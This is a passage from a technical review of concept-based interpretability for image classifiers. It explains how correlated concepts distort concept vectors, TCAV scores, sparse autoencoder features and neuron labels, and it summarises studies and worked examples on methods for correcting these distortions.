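| Noise (standard deviation) | Weight on water relative to boats | Cosine with water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The classifier gives water almost no weight when the activations are clean, because the boat direction is enough, but it uses water as extra evidence when they are noisy. The formula also requires enough photographs to measure the variation within each group, and a few dozen are rarely enough for a layer with thousands of activations.

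A tilt can have a large effect on a TCAV score, the share of a class's photographs for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. If $\nabla h$ is the gradient of that score, the effect of a step along the tilted vector is

$$\nabla h \cdot d = \nabla h \cdot u + 0.7\, \nabla h \cdot v$$

Suppose the score for the class "lake" rises with water and doesn't depend on boats. The first term is then zero and the second is positive for every lake photograph, so "boat" gets a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. A tilt of 0.07 would give the same result, because the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives. Kim and colleagues' significance test wouldn't detect this error, because the score would differ from scores obtained with random pictures as reliably as a correct one would.

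### Entangled vectors

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this problem entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. By their definition, a concept's vector is entangled with a second concept if every image that contains the second concept scores higher along the vector than every image without it. Real vectors rarely meet this strict condition, so in practice the researchers look at the cosine similarity between the vectors for different concepts.

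The synthetic dataset Elements makes it possible to control how often concepts occur together. Its pictures contain simple objects with a chosen colour, shape, texture, size and position. One network was trained on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. This is expected, because the two concepts apply to exactly the same objects in the third version, so the data provide no basis for separating them.

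Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as two colours, often had negative similarity, as the formula for the tilt predicts. Suppose each picture shows one object that is equally likely to be red, blue or green. Blue never occurs with red and occurs in half of the pictures without red, so the "red" vector has a tilt of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 towards blue, and the same towards green. The "red" and "blue" vectors then have a cosine of −0.5, even if the network represents the three colours in perpendicular directions. Nicolson and colleagues note that a vector like the "red" one also means "not blue" and "not green".

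Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect of correlated concepts on TCAV with the class "striped triangles". In the first version of the dataset, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too, although colour has no bearing on the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so they think it unlikely that the network uses red. But this is weak evidence if the test pictures follow the same rule as the training pictures. Every red object in them would then be a triangle, and a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes on them. Testing the network on red squares would give better evidence.

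Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, then trained vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for these features were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is chance. With pictures in which experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite features often became the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

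Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared a negative set. The formula for the tilt supports this. Pictures of either kind show vascular structures and the negatives don't, so both vectors contain a large component for the presence of vascular structures. The resulting TCAV scores looked medically sensible, with irregular features counting towards malignancy, but Nicolson and colleagues decline to interpret them because they doubt that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

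### High accuracy from the wrong examples

A natural way to check a concept vector is to measure how accurately it recognises the concept in new photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this check in *Probing the Probes* by deliberately training vectors on the wrong examples, using a ResNet50 and 148 object concepts from Broden.

For "horse", the procedure first trains an ordinary classifier on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. It then runs this classifier on more photographs without horses and collects 50 that are wrongly classified as showing a horse. A second classifier learns to separate these false positives from ordinary photographs without horses, so none of its training pictures is labelled as containing a horse. Across the 148 concepts, these second classifiers recognised the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary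 ones.

The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's predictive power comes from spurious correlations. Part of the similarity comes from the procedure, though. The false positives are the photographs that score highly along the first vector, so a second vector trained to pick them out will tend to point the same way, whatever made them score highly. Some of them may show cows, which resemble horses, rather than empty pastures. Annotators may also have missed a few horses. The 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how much of the vector is due to co-occurrence, but the 74% is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a vector represents its concept.

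Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested the vectors on photographs whose backgrounds they had replaced with random images that didn't contain the concept. The vectors came from classifiers, differences of means, or training on segmentation masks. They trained versions of each type with the same weights at every position in the image.

| Type of vector | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
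|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Classifier, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained on masks, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The vectors with the highest accuracy on the original photographs lost the most accuracy on images with pasted backgrounds. Pasting can create unnatural edges, which might explain some of the loss, but those edges should affect every type of vector, and the ones trained on masks lost much less. Images generated to match the vectors also suggest that the loss came from reliance on the background. Those for the "car" classifier contained road and vegetation, while those for the vector trained on masks looked more like shiny metal.

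Training on more pictures improved the classifiers and the vectors trained on masks, but not the differences of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive pictures, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can give it more weight. The result for the differences of means matches the formula for the tilt, since adding pictures doesn't change the underlying probabilities.

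### Backgrounds and pixel labels

Vectors trained on masks do better, but backgrounds still affect them. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, trained Net2Vec-style vectors for more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They then cut the objects out of the test photographs, pasted them onto different scenes, and measured the change in IoU relative to a mixture of scenes. These are the percentage changes for four concepts, averaged over the networks.

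| Concept | Field | Water | Road | Engine room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | +8.8 | +6.1 | +0.2 | −17.9 |
| boat | +18.0 | +14.0 | −10.9 | −37.9 |
| aeroplane | +11.3 | +8.5 | −0.2 | −26.9 |
| cat | −1.9 | −1.1 | +2.1 | −0.3 |

Schwalbe and colleagues expected animals to be harder to outline against vegetation but found the opposite. They think the vectors probably use the usual background as additional evidence for the animal. Another possible explanation follows from the formula for the tilt. With pixel labels, the negatives are mostly the surroundings of the object, so if $A$ means "this pixel is cow" and $B$ means "this pixel is grass", then $P(B \mid A)$ is 0 and $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ might be 0.6. The tilt is −0.6, which means that grass counts as evidence against a cow. The vector would then separate cows from grass very well, but would do worse against an engine room, whose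 pixels it was never trained to reject.

Neither explanation fits every row. Boats did better on fields than on water, and fields also helped aeroplanes, so plain backgrounds are probably easier in general than cluttered ones. Schwalbe and colleagues call the drops on road scenes alarming, because a vision system for a car should recognise animals on roads. For the twenty Pascal VOC concepts, the change on roads ranged from −10.9% to +2.4% and was usually small, while engine rooms had a much bigger effect.

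Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new vectors on objects pasted onto random scenes. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the original ones. They did better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. One new background per training picture was enough. If a concept still does badly on some backgrounds after this training, they suggest that the cause may be the network's own representation rather than the training pictures.

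### Comparing near neighbours directly

Training concept vectors against random images doesn't fully separate concepts that look alike. Kim and colleagues noted that the vectors for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Unlike most random images, the example images for both concepts show hair, and usually a face as well, so both vectors contain components for hair and faces.

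Their remedy is a relative concept vector. Instead of separating brown hair from random pictures, the classifier separates brown hair from black hair. If brown hair shifts the activations by $s + b$ and black hair by $s + k$, where $s$ is whatever they share, the difference between their means is

$$(s + b) - (s + k) = b - k$$

Training a concept vector to separate brown hair from black hair cancels what the two concepts share. The vector then measures whether a picture looks more like brown hair than black hair, which is a narrower question than whether it shows brown hair. A picture without any hair can still get a score, but that score means little.

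Other features that appear alongside the hair cancel only if they are equally common in both sets. If 30% of the people with brown hair wear glasses and 10% of those with black hair do, the relative vector tilts towards glasses by 0.2. The method is most useful when the two sets differ only in the property of interest. The regular and irregular vascular structures in the melanoma example would be good candidates.

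### Making the vectors perpendicular

Another approach starts from vectors that already exist and pushes them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the vectors for all concepts together and add a penalty when they are not perpendicular:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the ordinary training objective, which keeps each vector pointing towards its concept. Each row of $C$ is one concept vector, so $CC^{\top}$ is the table of cosine similarities between them, and $I$ is the table they would have if they were all perpendicular. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.5, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, because the cosine appears twice in the table. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training usually starts from the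 ordinary vectors, and Erogullari and colleagues suggest stopping early if the vectors become noticeably worse at detecting their concepts.

They applied this to CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, and to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds in which they made certain beaks and tails occur together 70% of the time. Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors became perpendicular or nearly so, while their average AUC, a measure of how well they detect their concepts, fell only slightly. The vectors' ability to detect their concepts collapsed when $\alpha$ was too large.

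The method assumes that vectors for different concepts should be perpendicular. This is right when their similarity comes only from co-occurrence, but related concepts may share features that a faithful explanation should keep. Two invented pairs of vectors, each with a cosine of 0.5, show the difference. In the first, the true directions for boats and water, $u$ and $v$, are perpendicular, and co-occurrence has tilted each vector towards the other. In the second, the vectors for "beard" and "moustache" share a component $s$ for facial hair. The beard vector also has a component $c$ for hair on the chin, and the moustache vector has a component $l$ for hair on the upper lip. Rotating the vectors in each pair apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives the following results.

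| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.97u + 0.26v | u |
| water | 0.26u + 0.97v | v |
| beard | 0.71s + 0.71c | 0.58s + 0.79c − 0.21l |
| moustache | 0.71s + 0.71l | 0.58s − 0.21c + 0.79l |

The correction recovers the true directions for boats and water, but for facial hair it weakens the shared component and introduces a new error, because hair on the upper lip now counts as evidence against a beard. The penalty was 0.5 for both pairs, so cosine similarities alone can't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

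Detection scores don't resolve this either. In one of the CelebA experiments, "Young" lost the most AUC after the correction and "Pale Skin" gained the most. The correction may have removed part of what makes a face look young, or only a cue, such as make-up, that is correlated with youth in photographs of celebrities. In the second case, a correct vector would have a lower AUC on CelebA than a tilted one.

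The best evidence for the method comes from using the vectors to change a network's behaviour. Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" vector to an image-generating model's internal representation of faces. The ordinary vector produced moustaches and eyeglasses as well as ties, while the perpendicular one produced a tie with much less effect on the rest of the face. In another test, they put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. A classifier trained on these pictures relied on the timestamp to recognise blond hair. Suppressing its activations along the ordinary timestamp vector made it slightly better on timestamped pictures but considerably worse on clean ones. With the perpendicular vector, it did well on both.

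A timestamp and a white box have little in common visually, so the assumption is close to true by design here. The result is therefore little evidence about related concepts such as beards and moustaches. Erogullari and colleagues allow a weaker penalty for chosen pairs, which could protect related concepts, but someone has to know beforehand which pairs are related.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that making a concept vector perpendicular to a few others constrains it little, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. They expect the penalty to be useful only if many concepts are trained together. They also tried subtracting from a vector the part it shares with its false-positive vector, which made roads and vegetation much less prominent in the images for "car". They leave open whether this works better than adding the false positives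 to the negative training images. Adding them seems safer for related concepts, because it changes the training data without imposing an angle between the vectors.

### Using the class label to remove a confounder

Correlated concepts also affect networks designed to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Heidemann and others studied correlated concepts in such networks in 2023. If the labels "red" and "triangle" always appear together in the training data, the network can predict both from colour without losing accuracy on the training images.

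*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses hidden factors that affect both an image and its concept labels. Suppose some photographs of birds were taken at dusk. The wings look darker in these photographs, so annotators are more likely to label them "dark wings". A network trained on these labels may then learn to detect dusk.

One solution uses two-stage regression, a method from economics. It relies on an instrument, a variable related to the concept but not to the hidden factor. Here the instrument is the class label, the bird's species.

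1. Predict each concept from the species alone. In the simplest case, this replaces every bird's "dark wings" label with the average for its species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photographs.
3. Train a second model to predict the species from the predicted concepts.
4. Subtract the overall average from each predicted concept to get the explanation.

If dusk is equally common in photographs of every species, it raises each species' average for "dark wings" by the same amount, and the last step removes that amount. In a simulation where Bahadori and Heckerman knew the true concepts, ordinary training stayed biased however much data they added, and the two-stage method came closer to the truth. When the hidden factor and the class affected the data in perpendicular directions, the method recovered the true concepts almost perfectly with enough data. They add that the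 corrected labels can also replace the original ones when training concept vectors for TCAV.

The method requires the hidden factor to be independent of the class, which rules out many of the cases in which co-occurrence causes trouble. Water is much more common in photographs of boats than in photographs of cars, so averaging by class keeps the association. The method also discards real differences within a class. In many species the males are colourful and the females brown, but the first step gives every bird of a species the same value. Bahadori and Heckerman found that a model could predict 112 of the 312 concepts in a standard bird dataset more accurately from the photographs than from the species. They suggest noise or hidden confounders as the cause, but real differences between individual birds could produce the same result.

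### Dividing the variance between concepts

Concept vectors and probes usually treat concepts one at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that this causes the confounding. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label, rather than checking whether a concept can be read from the layer.

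ICON starts with a set of images labeled for all the concepts. It finds a weighted combination of the labels, including the class label, and a weighted combination of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. For each pair, it then ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. The top concept is assigned all the variation it can explain, and each later concept is assigned only what it adds to the concepts above it. ICON reports the variation that the concepts and the class label don't explain as a separate share.

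A simplified example shows why the order matters. Suppose the labels for boats and water have a correlation of 0.7, and a single activation depends either on boats alone or on boats and water in a ratio of 1 to 0.8.

| What the activation depends on | Explained by boats alone | Explained by water alone | Added by water after boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| boats | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| boats and water, 1 to 0.8 | 88% | 82% | 12% |

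In the first row, a method that considers water alone gives it 49%, although the activation doesn't depend on it. ICON's rule correctly gives it nothing. In the second row, the activation depends on water almost as much as on boats, but the rule gives boats 88% and water 12% because the stronger concept gets everything they share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention. When two concepts overlap, the data don't determine how to split the shared part. They chose a rule that produces few false positives, but it can make a real, slightly weaker influence look negligible.

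Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial pictures for which they could work out each concept's true importance by changing the concept in the simulation. Of the 100 concepts in the pool, 15 influenced the network's activations, two of them as confounders. The other 85 had no importance, although most of them could be correlated with an important concept. Each method received 30 concepts from the pool and 500 test pictures. The researchers measured error at the last two layers before the output, on a scale from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement).

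| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |

For each of the seven other methods, which included linear probes and two kinds of concept vector, confounders and spuriously correlated concepts accounted for 65–79% of the error at these layers. When the spurious correlations rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the unimportant concepts grew to 8 to 12 times its original value, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 times for ICON. At the output, where there is only one number to explain, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

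The method also did well on real photographs with a simulated microscope lens added. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without the lens, then analysed it using test sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. On every test set, ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%.

For a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex. The probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to chance. This supports ICON's attribution, because a network that had learned real signs of drinking should have kept more of its accuracy.

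Like any method with a fixed vocabulary, ICON can't identify a concept that nobody labelled. The unexplained share is large when a concept is missing, but it also includes concepts that the network represents nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's findings with further tests, because it only measures correlations between labels and activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that unsupervised methods, which don't use concept labels, might separate concepts more reliably. A widely used example is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, one per unit, and rebuilds each activation as a constant plus a sum of a few of these directions. Nobody has to choose positive and negative pictures, but correlated concepts can still end up in the same unit.

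Suppose the dictionary has a unit that is 1 for photographs with boats and 0 for the rest, and no unit for water. As before, 80% of boat photographs and 10% of the others show water, and boats appear in 30% of all photographs. To rebuild the activations as accurately as possible, the constant should be the average activation without boats, which is $0.1v$. The unit's direction should then be whatever turns this into the average activation with boats:

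$$(u + 0.8v) - 0.1v = u + 0.7v$$

This is the same tilted vector. Ignoring noise, its average squared error is 0.11, compared with 0.21 if the unit used the pure boat direction $u$ with the best constant. Training therefore favours the mixture. This effect, which researchers named feature hedging in 2025, arises when the dictionary has too few units for the features in the data and those features are correlated.

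A second unit for water would bring the error to zero and remove this reason for the tilt. An even larger dictionary can bring the problem back in another form, because sparse autoencoders are also trained with a penalty on using their units, commonly the sum of the units' activations. With separate units for boats and water, the penalty for a boat on water is 1 + 1 = 2. A single unit whose direction lies halfway between $u$ and $v$ can represent the same picture exactly with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

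If the dictionary has three units, the loss is lowest with one unit for boats on water, one for boats without water and one for water without boats. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.47. The unit whose direction is exactly $u$ looks most like a boat detector, but it is inactive for 80% of the boats.

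## Changing the image to test what drives a filter

A filter that responds to trains in labelled photographs may be responding to the rails, because most trains are on rails. The direct way to test this is to vary one while holding the other fixed. This takes four kinds of image: trains on rails, trains without rails (on the back of a lorry, for example), rails without a train, and scenes with neither. Suppose a filter labelled "train" has these invented mean activations.

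| | Rails | No rails |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 9 |
| No train | 3 | 2 |

Adding a train raises the activation by 10 − 3 = 7 with rails and by 9 − 2 = 7 without them. Adding rails raises it by 10 − 9 = 1 with a train and by 3 − 2 = 1 without one. The label is right, although rails contribute a little. If rails drove the filter, the activations would look like this:

| | Rails | No rails |
|---|---|---|
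| Train | 10 | 3 |
| No train | 9 | 2 |

Now rails add 7 and a train adds only 1, so the label is wrong. Both filters give 10 for a train on rails and 2 for neither, and most photographs are of these two kinds. Suppose 90% of the photographs with trains show rails and 5% of the others do. The filter that responds mainly to trains then averages 9.9 on photographs with trains and 2.05 on the rest, a difference of 7.85. The filter that responds mainly to rails averages 9.3 and 2.35, a difference of 6.95, so in ordinary photographs it looks almost as much like a train detector as the first filter does.

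Testing all four combinations of train and rails matters because removing one object can suggest the wrong label. Suppose the activation is 10 for a train on rails, 3 for either one alone and 2 for neither. The filter responds strongly only when both are present, so the right label is "train on rails". Removing only the rails lowers the activation from 10 to 3, which seems to show that rails drive the filter, but removing only the train causes the same drop.

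Researchers can only use the test to distinguish between concepts they varied. The images in the four cells also have to match in other ways. If all the trains without rails are in museums, the lighting and the background change along with the rails. Researchers get their test images in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control each allows over the rest of the picture.

### Photographs from a web search

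The easiest way to test a label on new images is to search the web for images that match it. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) did this in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, using a network they had trained on the ten largest scene categories of SUN2012, a collection of labelled photographs. They examined the 64 units of a late layer.

The labels came from concept induction, which searches a large hierarchy of concepts for a description that fits one set of examples and not another. For each unit, the positive set $P$ held the images that reached at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation, and the negative set $N$ held those that reached at most 20%. The score of a description is the share of all these images that it puts on the correct side:

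$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{p \in P : \text{description fits}\}| + |\{n \in N : \text{description does not fit}\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

Sen Sarma and colleagues then retrieved up to 100 pictures from Google Images for each label. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch activated the unit, which happened for 32 of the 64 units. They used a second, smaller batch for the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. For 29 of the 32 units, pictures of the target concept produced significantly higher activations than pictures retrieved for other labels. These are four of the 32 confirmed units.

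| Unit | Label | Target pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Mean activation, target | Mean activation, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | snowy mountain | 95.00% | 52.57% | 5.58 | 1.22 |
| 47 | crosswalk | 81.25% | 23.42% | 3.20 | 0.29 |
| 23 | fence | 98.75% | 77.85% | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| 28 | cars | 97.50% | 72.79% | 1.66 | 1.59 |

The "cars" unit shows why a high response rate on target pictures is weak evidence by itself. It responded to nearly every picture of cars, but almost as strongly to everything else, and it was one of the three units that failed the second test.

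The "snowy mountain" unit is a better detector than its 52.57% suggests. The published medians are consistent with a lenient rule that counts any activation above zero, and the unit's mean activation was more than four times as high on the target pictures as on the others. Some of the "other" pictures may also have been snowy mountains. The percentages in the second test are consistent with a pool of 1,260 pictures, 20 for each of the other 63 units, and five of those units were also labeled "snowy mountain". That overlap could account for up to 8 percentage points.

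But neither test separates snow from mountains. The other pictures came from searches for things like toilets and crosswalks, and contain neither. A unit that responds only to snow, or only to a jagged ridge against the sky, could produce the same results. Pictures of snowy streets and bare mountains would show each feature without the other. The network may never have learned the difference, because "snowy mountain" was one of its ten categories and the other nine were rooms, roads and buildings.

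### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), from the same research group, measured false responses more carefully in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They calculated the share of pictures without the target concept that activate a unit above each of four thresholds, set as percentages of the unit's maximum activation. They call this share the label's error margin.

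| Label | Unit | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 62 | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| skyscraper | 63 | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| central reservation | 43 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

A strong response is therefore much better evidence for the label than a weak one. But Dalal and colleagues mistakenly conclude that when the "buffet" unit passes 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. The 12.4% is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the unit, not the share of activating pictures that lack a buffet. If 1% of images showed a buffet, among 10,000 images the unit would pass the threshold on at most 84 of the 100 with a buffet and on about 1,225 of the 9,900 without one, so about 94% of the detections would be wrong. The claim would hold only if roughly half of all images showed buffets.

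Dalal and colleagues checked the margins on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying online workers to add missing labels. The rate of false responses was significantly lower than on the Google pictures in 72 of 132 comparisons, but much higher for some concepts. At the 20% threshold, it rose from 12.4% on the Google pictures to 25.8% on ADE20K for "buffet", and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk". An error margin is therefore specific to the pictures used to estimate it and can be too low for others.

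Requiring several units to respond at once lowers the rate of false responses. Three units with the label "skyscraper" each responded to between 52% and 70% of the pictures without skyscrapers. All three responded together to 29% of these pictures and to 95% of the pictures with skyscrapers. With a fourth unit, the rates fell to 13% and 81%. Requiring agreement helps when the units make different mistakes. But if all four respond to rows of identical windows, for example, their agreement is not evidence for "skyscraper" over "rows of windows".

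### Generated images

An image generator can produce pictures for any label, including labels that no dataset has. Kopf and colleagues built their benchmark, CoSy, on this idea. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate pictures, 50 per label in most of the experiments. The usual prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average each activation map to get one number per picture.
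3. Compare the two groups of numbers.

One score is the AUC, the share of all pairs of one generated and one control picture in which the generated picture activates the unit more. The other is the mean activation difference:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated pictures} - \text{mean on control pictures}}{\text{standard deviation on control pictures}}$$

Kopf and colleagues tested the procedure on output units, whose correct label is the name of a class. In four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Output units responded similarly to generated pictures and real photographs of their class, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones. This partly answers the objection that generated images are unlike the network's training images, which is why Dreyer and colleagues prefer to describe units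 with real images. The objection is stronger for unusual labels, because generators draw them less reliably than ordinary classes.

They then scored the labels that three methods gave to 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. The third method, INVERT, picks the label with the highest AUC on a labelled dataset.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
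| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage because it maximises the same kind of score that the benchmark uses. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a generator can't draw well, so its low scores are partly due to the generator. In a separate test on ResNet18, all the methods scored lower on earlier layers.

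These scores say little about confounding concepts, because generators add typical surroundings. Asked for a train, a generator will usually draw rails as well. Take the filter that rails drive, with activations of 10, 3, 9 and 2, and suppose that nearly all the control pictures show neither concept, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If 90% of the generated trains are on rails and half of the generated rails have a train on them, the scores are

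$$\text{MAD}_{\text{train}} = \frac{9.3 - 2}{2} = 3.65 \qquad \text{MAD}_{\text{rails}} = \frac{9.5 - 2}{2} = 3.75$$

The wrong label scores almost as high as the right one, and the AUC would be close to 1 for both. The control pictures make the test too easy, because almost anything connected with railways scores higher than a random photograph. The close-up prompt probably removes some of the background, but Kopf and colleagues found that a plain "photo of" prompt worked better for scenes. A sharper test would be to generate pictures from the prompts "a train on the back of a lorry" and "an empty railway track", and check that the pictures show what the prompts describe.

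Newer methods use generated pictures to find labels as well as to test them. In *LINE*, a language model proposes a concept, a generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. The search can correct a wrong first guess if the language model proposes the right concept. For example, one unit was first labeled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting. The prompts vary camera angle and lighting but don't specify a setting, so the background is whatever the generator usually draws with the concept.

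On CoSy, LINE's average AUC over six networks was 0.95, the highest of the methods compared. LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures strongly activate a unit, so it ought to do well on a benchmark that also uses generated pictures. The comparison on real photographs is therefore more informative. For the two networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect's labels correlated better with the units' activations on real images than LINE's did, although LINE had the higher AUC on both. No method reached an average correlation of 0.1 on any network.

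*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses a simpler score, the activation rate, which is the share of pictures generated from a proposed label that significantly activate the unit. The method discards labels whose rate is below the average for all proposed labels, but a label for a confounding concept would still pass if the generator also draws the concept that drives the unit.

### Similar images that leave the filter off

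Random controls are too easy because they differ from the target images in almost every way. Contrastive examples are harder controls that closely resemble the images a unit responds to but activate it only weakly. If a unit responds to cartons and the images that activate it most strongly show cats sitting in cartons, its contrastive examples should show cats without cartons.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection*, published in April 2026, finds these images automatically. For each of a unit's 30 strongest images, it takes the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. CLIP represents each image as a vector of length 1. If $\phi^+$ is the vector of the strong image and $\phi^-$ that of its contrastive partner, the method subtracts some of what they share:

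$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle \, \phi^-$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much of the component along $\phi^-$ to subtract, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The method then adds up the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose CLIP vector best fits the sum.

Suppose the CLIP directions $c$ for carton and $f$ for cat are perpendicular. Suppose also that the strong image is $0.6c + 0.8f$ and its partner, which shows only a cat, is $f$.

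| $\gamma$ | Result | Fit with "carton" | Fit with "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6c + 0.8f | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6c + 0.4f | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6c | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

The researchers tested the method on 200 units from each of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders. One of their measures is a unit's mean activation on pictures generated from its label, as a percentage of its maximum activation on real images. These are the results with a fixed vocabulary and $\gamma = 1$. The last column shows how well the label predicts activations on real images, measured with SigLIP.

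| Method | Activation on generated pictures, ResNet-50 | AUC, average of four | Correlation on real images, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Weighted sums (Oikarinen and Weng) | 31.0% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

Across the four sources and three vocabularies, activation on generated pictures was 14% higher than with SemanticLens, the method it extends, 11% higher than with the weighted sums and 6% higher than with CLIP-Dissect. These gains are relative; the absolute gains were a few percentage points. The weighted sums still predicted activations on real images better, as they are trained to do.

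Contrastive images also improve the candidate labels. The researchers showed a vision-language model a grid of strong images, alone or next to a grid of contrastive ones, and asked for three labels per unit. Adding the contrastive grid raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. With the largest model, it also improved the correlation between the labels and the units' activations by more than 18%.

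Contrastive Semantic Projection is best at separating concepts that co-occur, which averages don't show. For one sparse-autoencoder unit, it chose the label "spider web", while other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". Almost all of the images that activated the unit most strongly showed spiders, but one of the top five showed a web without a spider. Images generated for "spider web" activated the unit strongly, while those generated for the spider labels activated it only weakly. Together, these images come close to a two-by-two test, because each concept appears at least partly without the other.

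The method can also subtract too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the method labeled the unit "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label became "African elephant".

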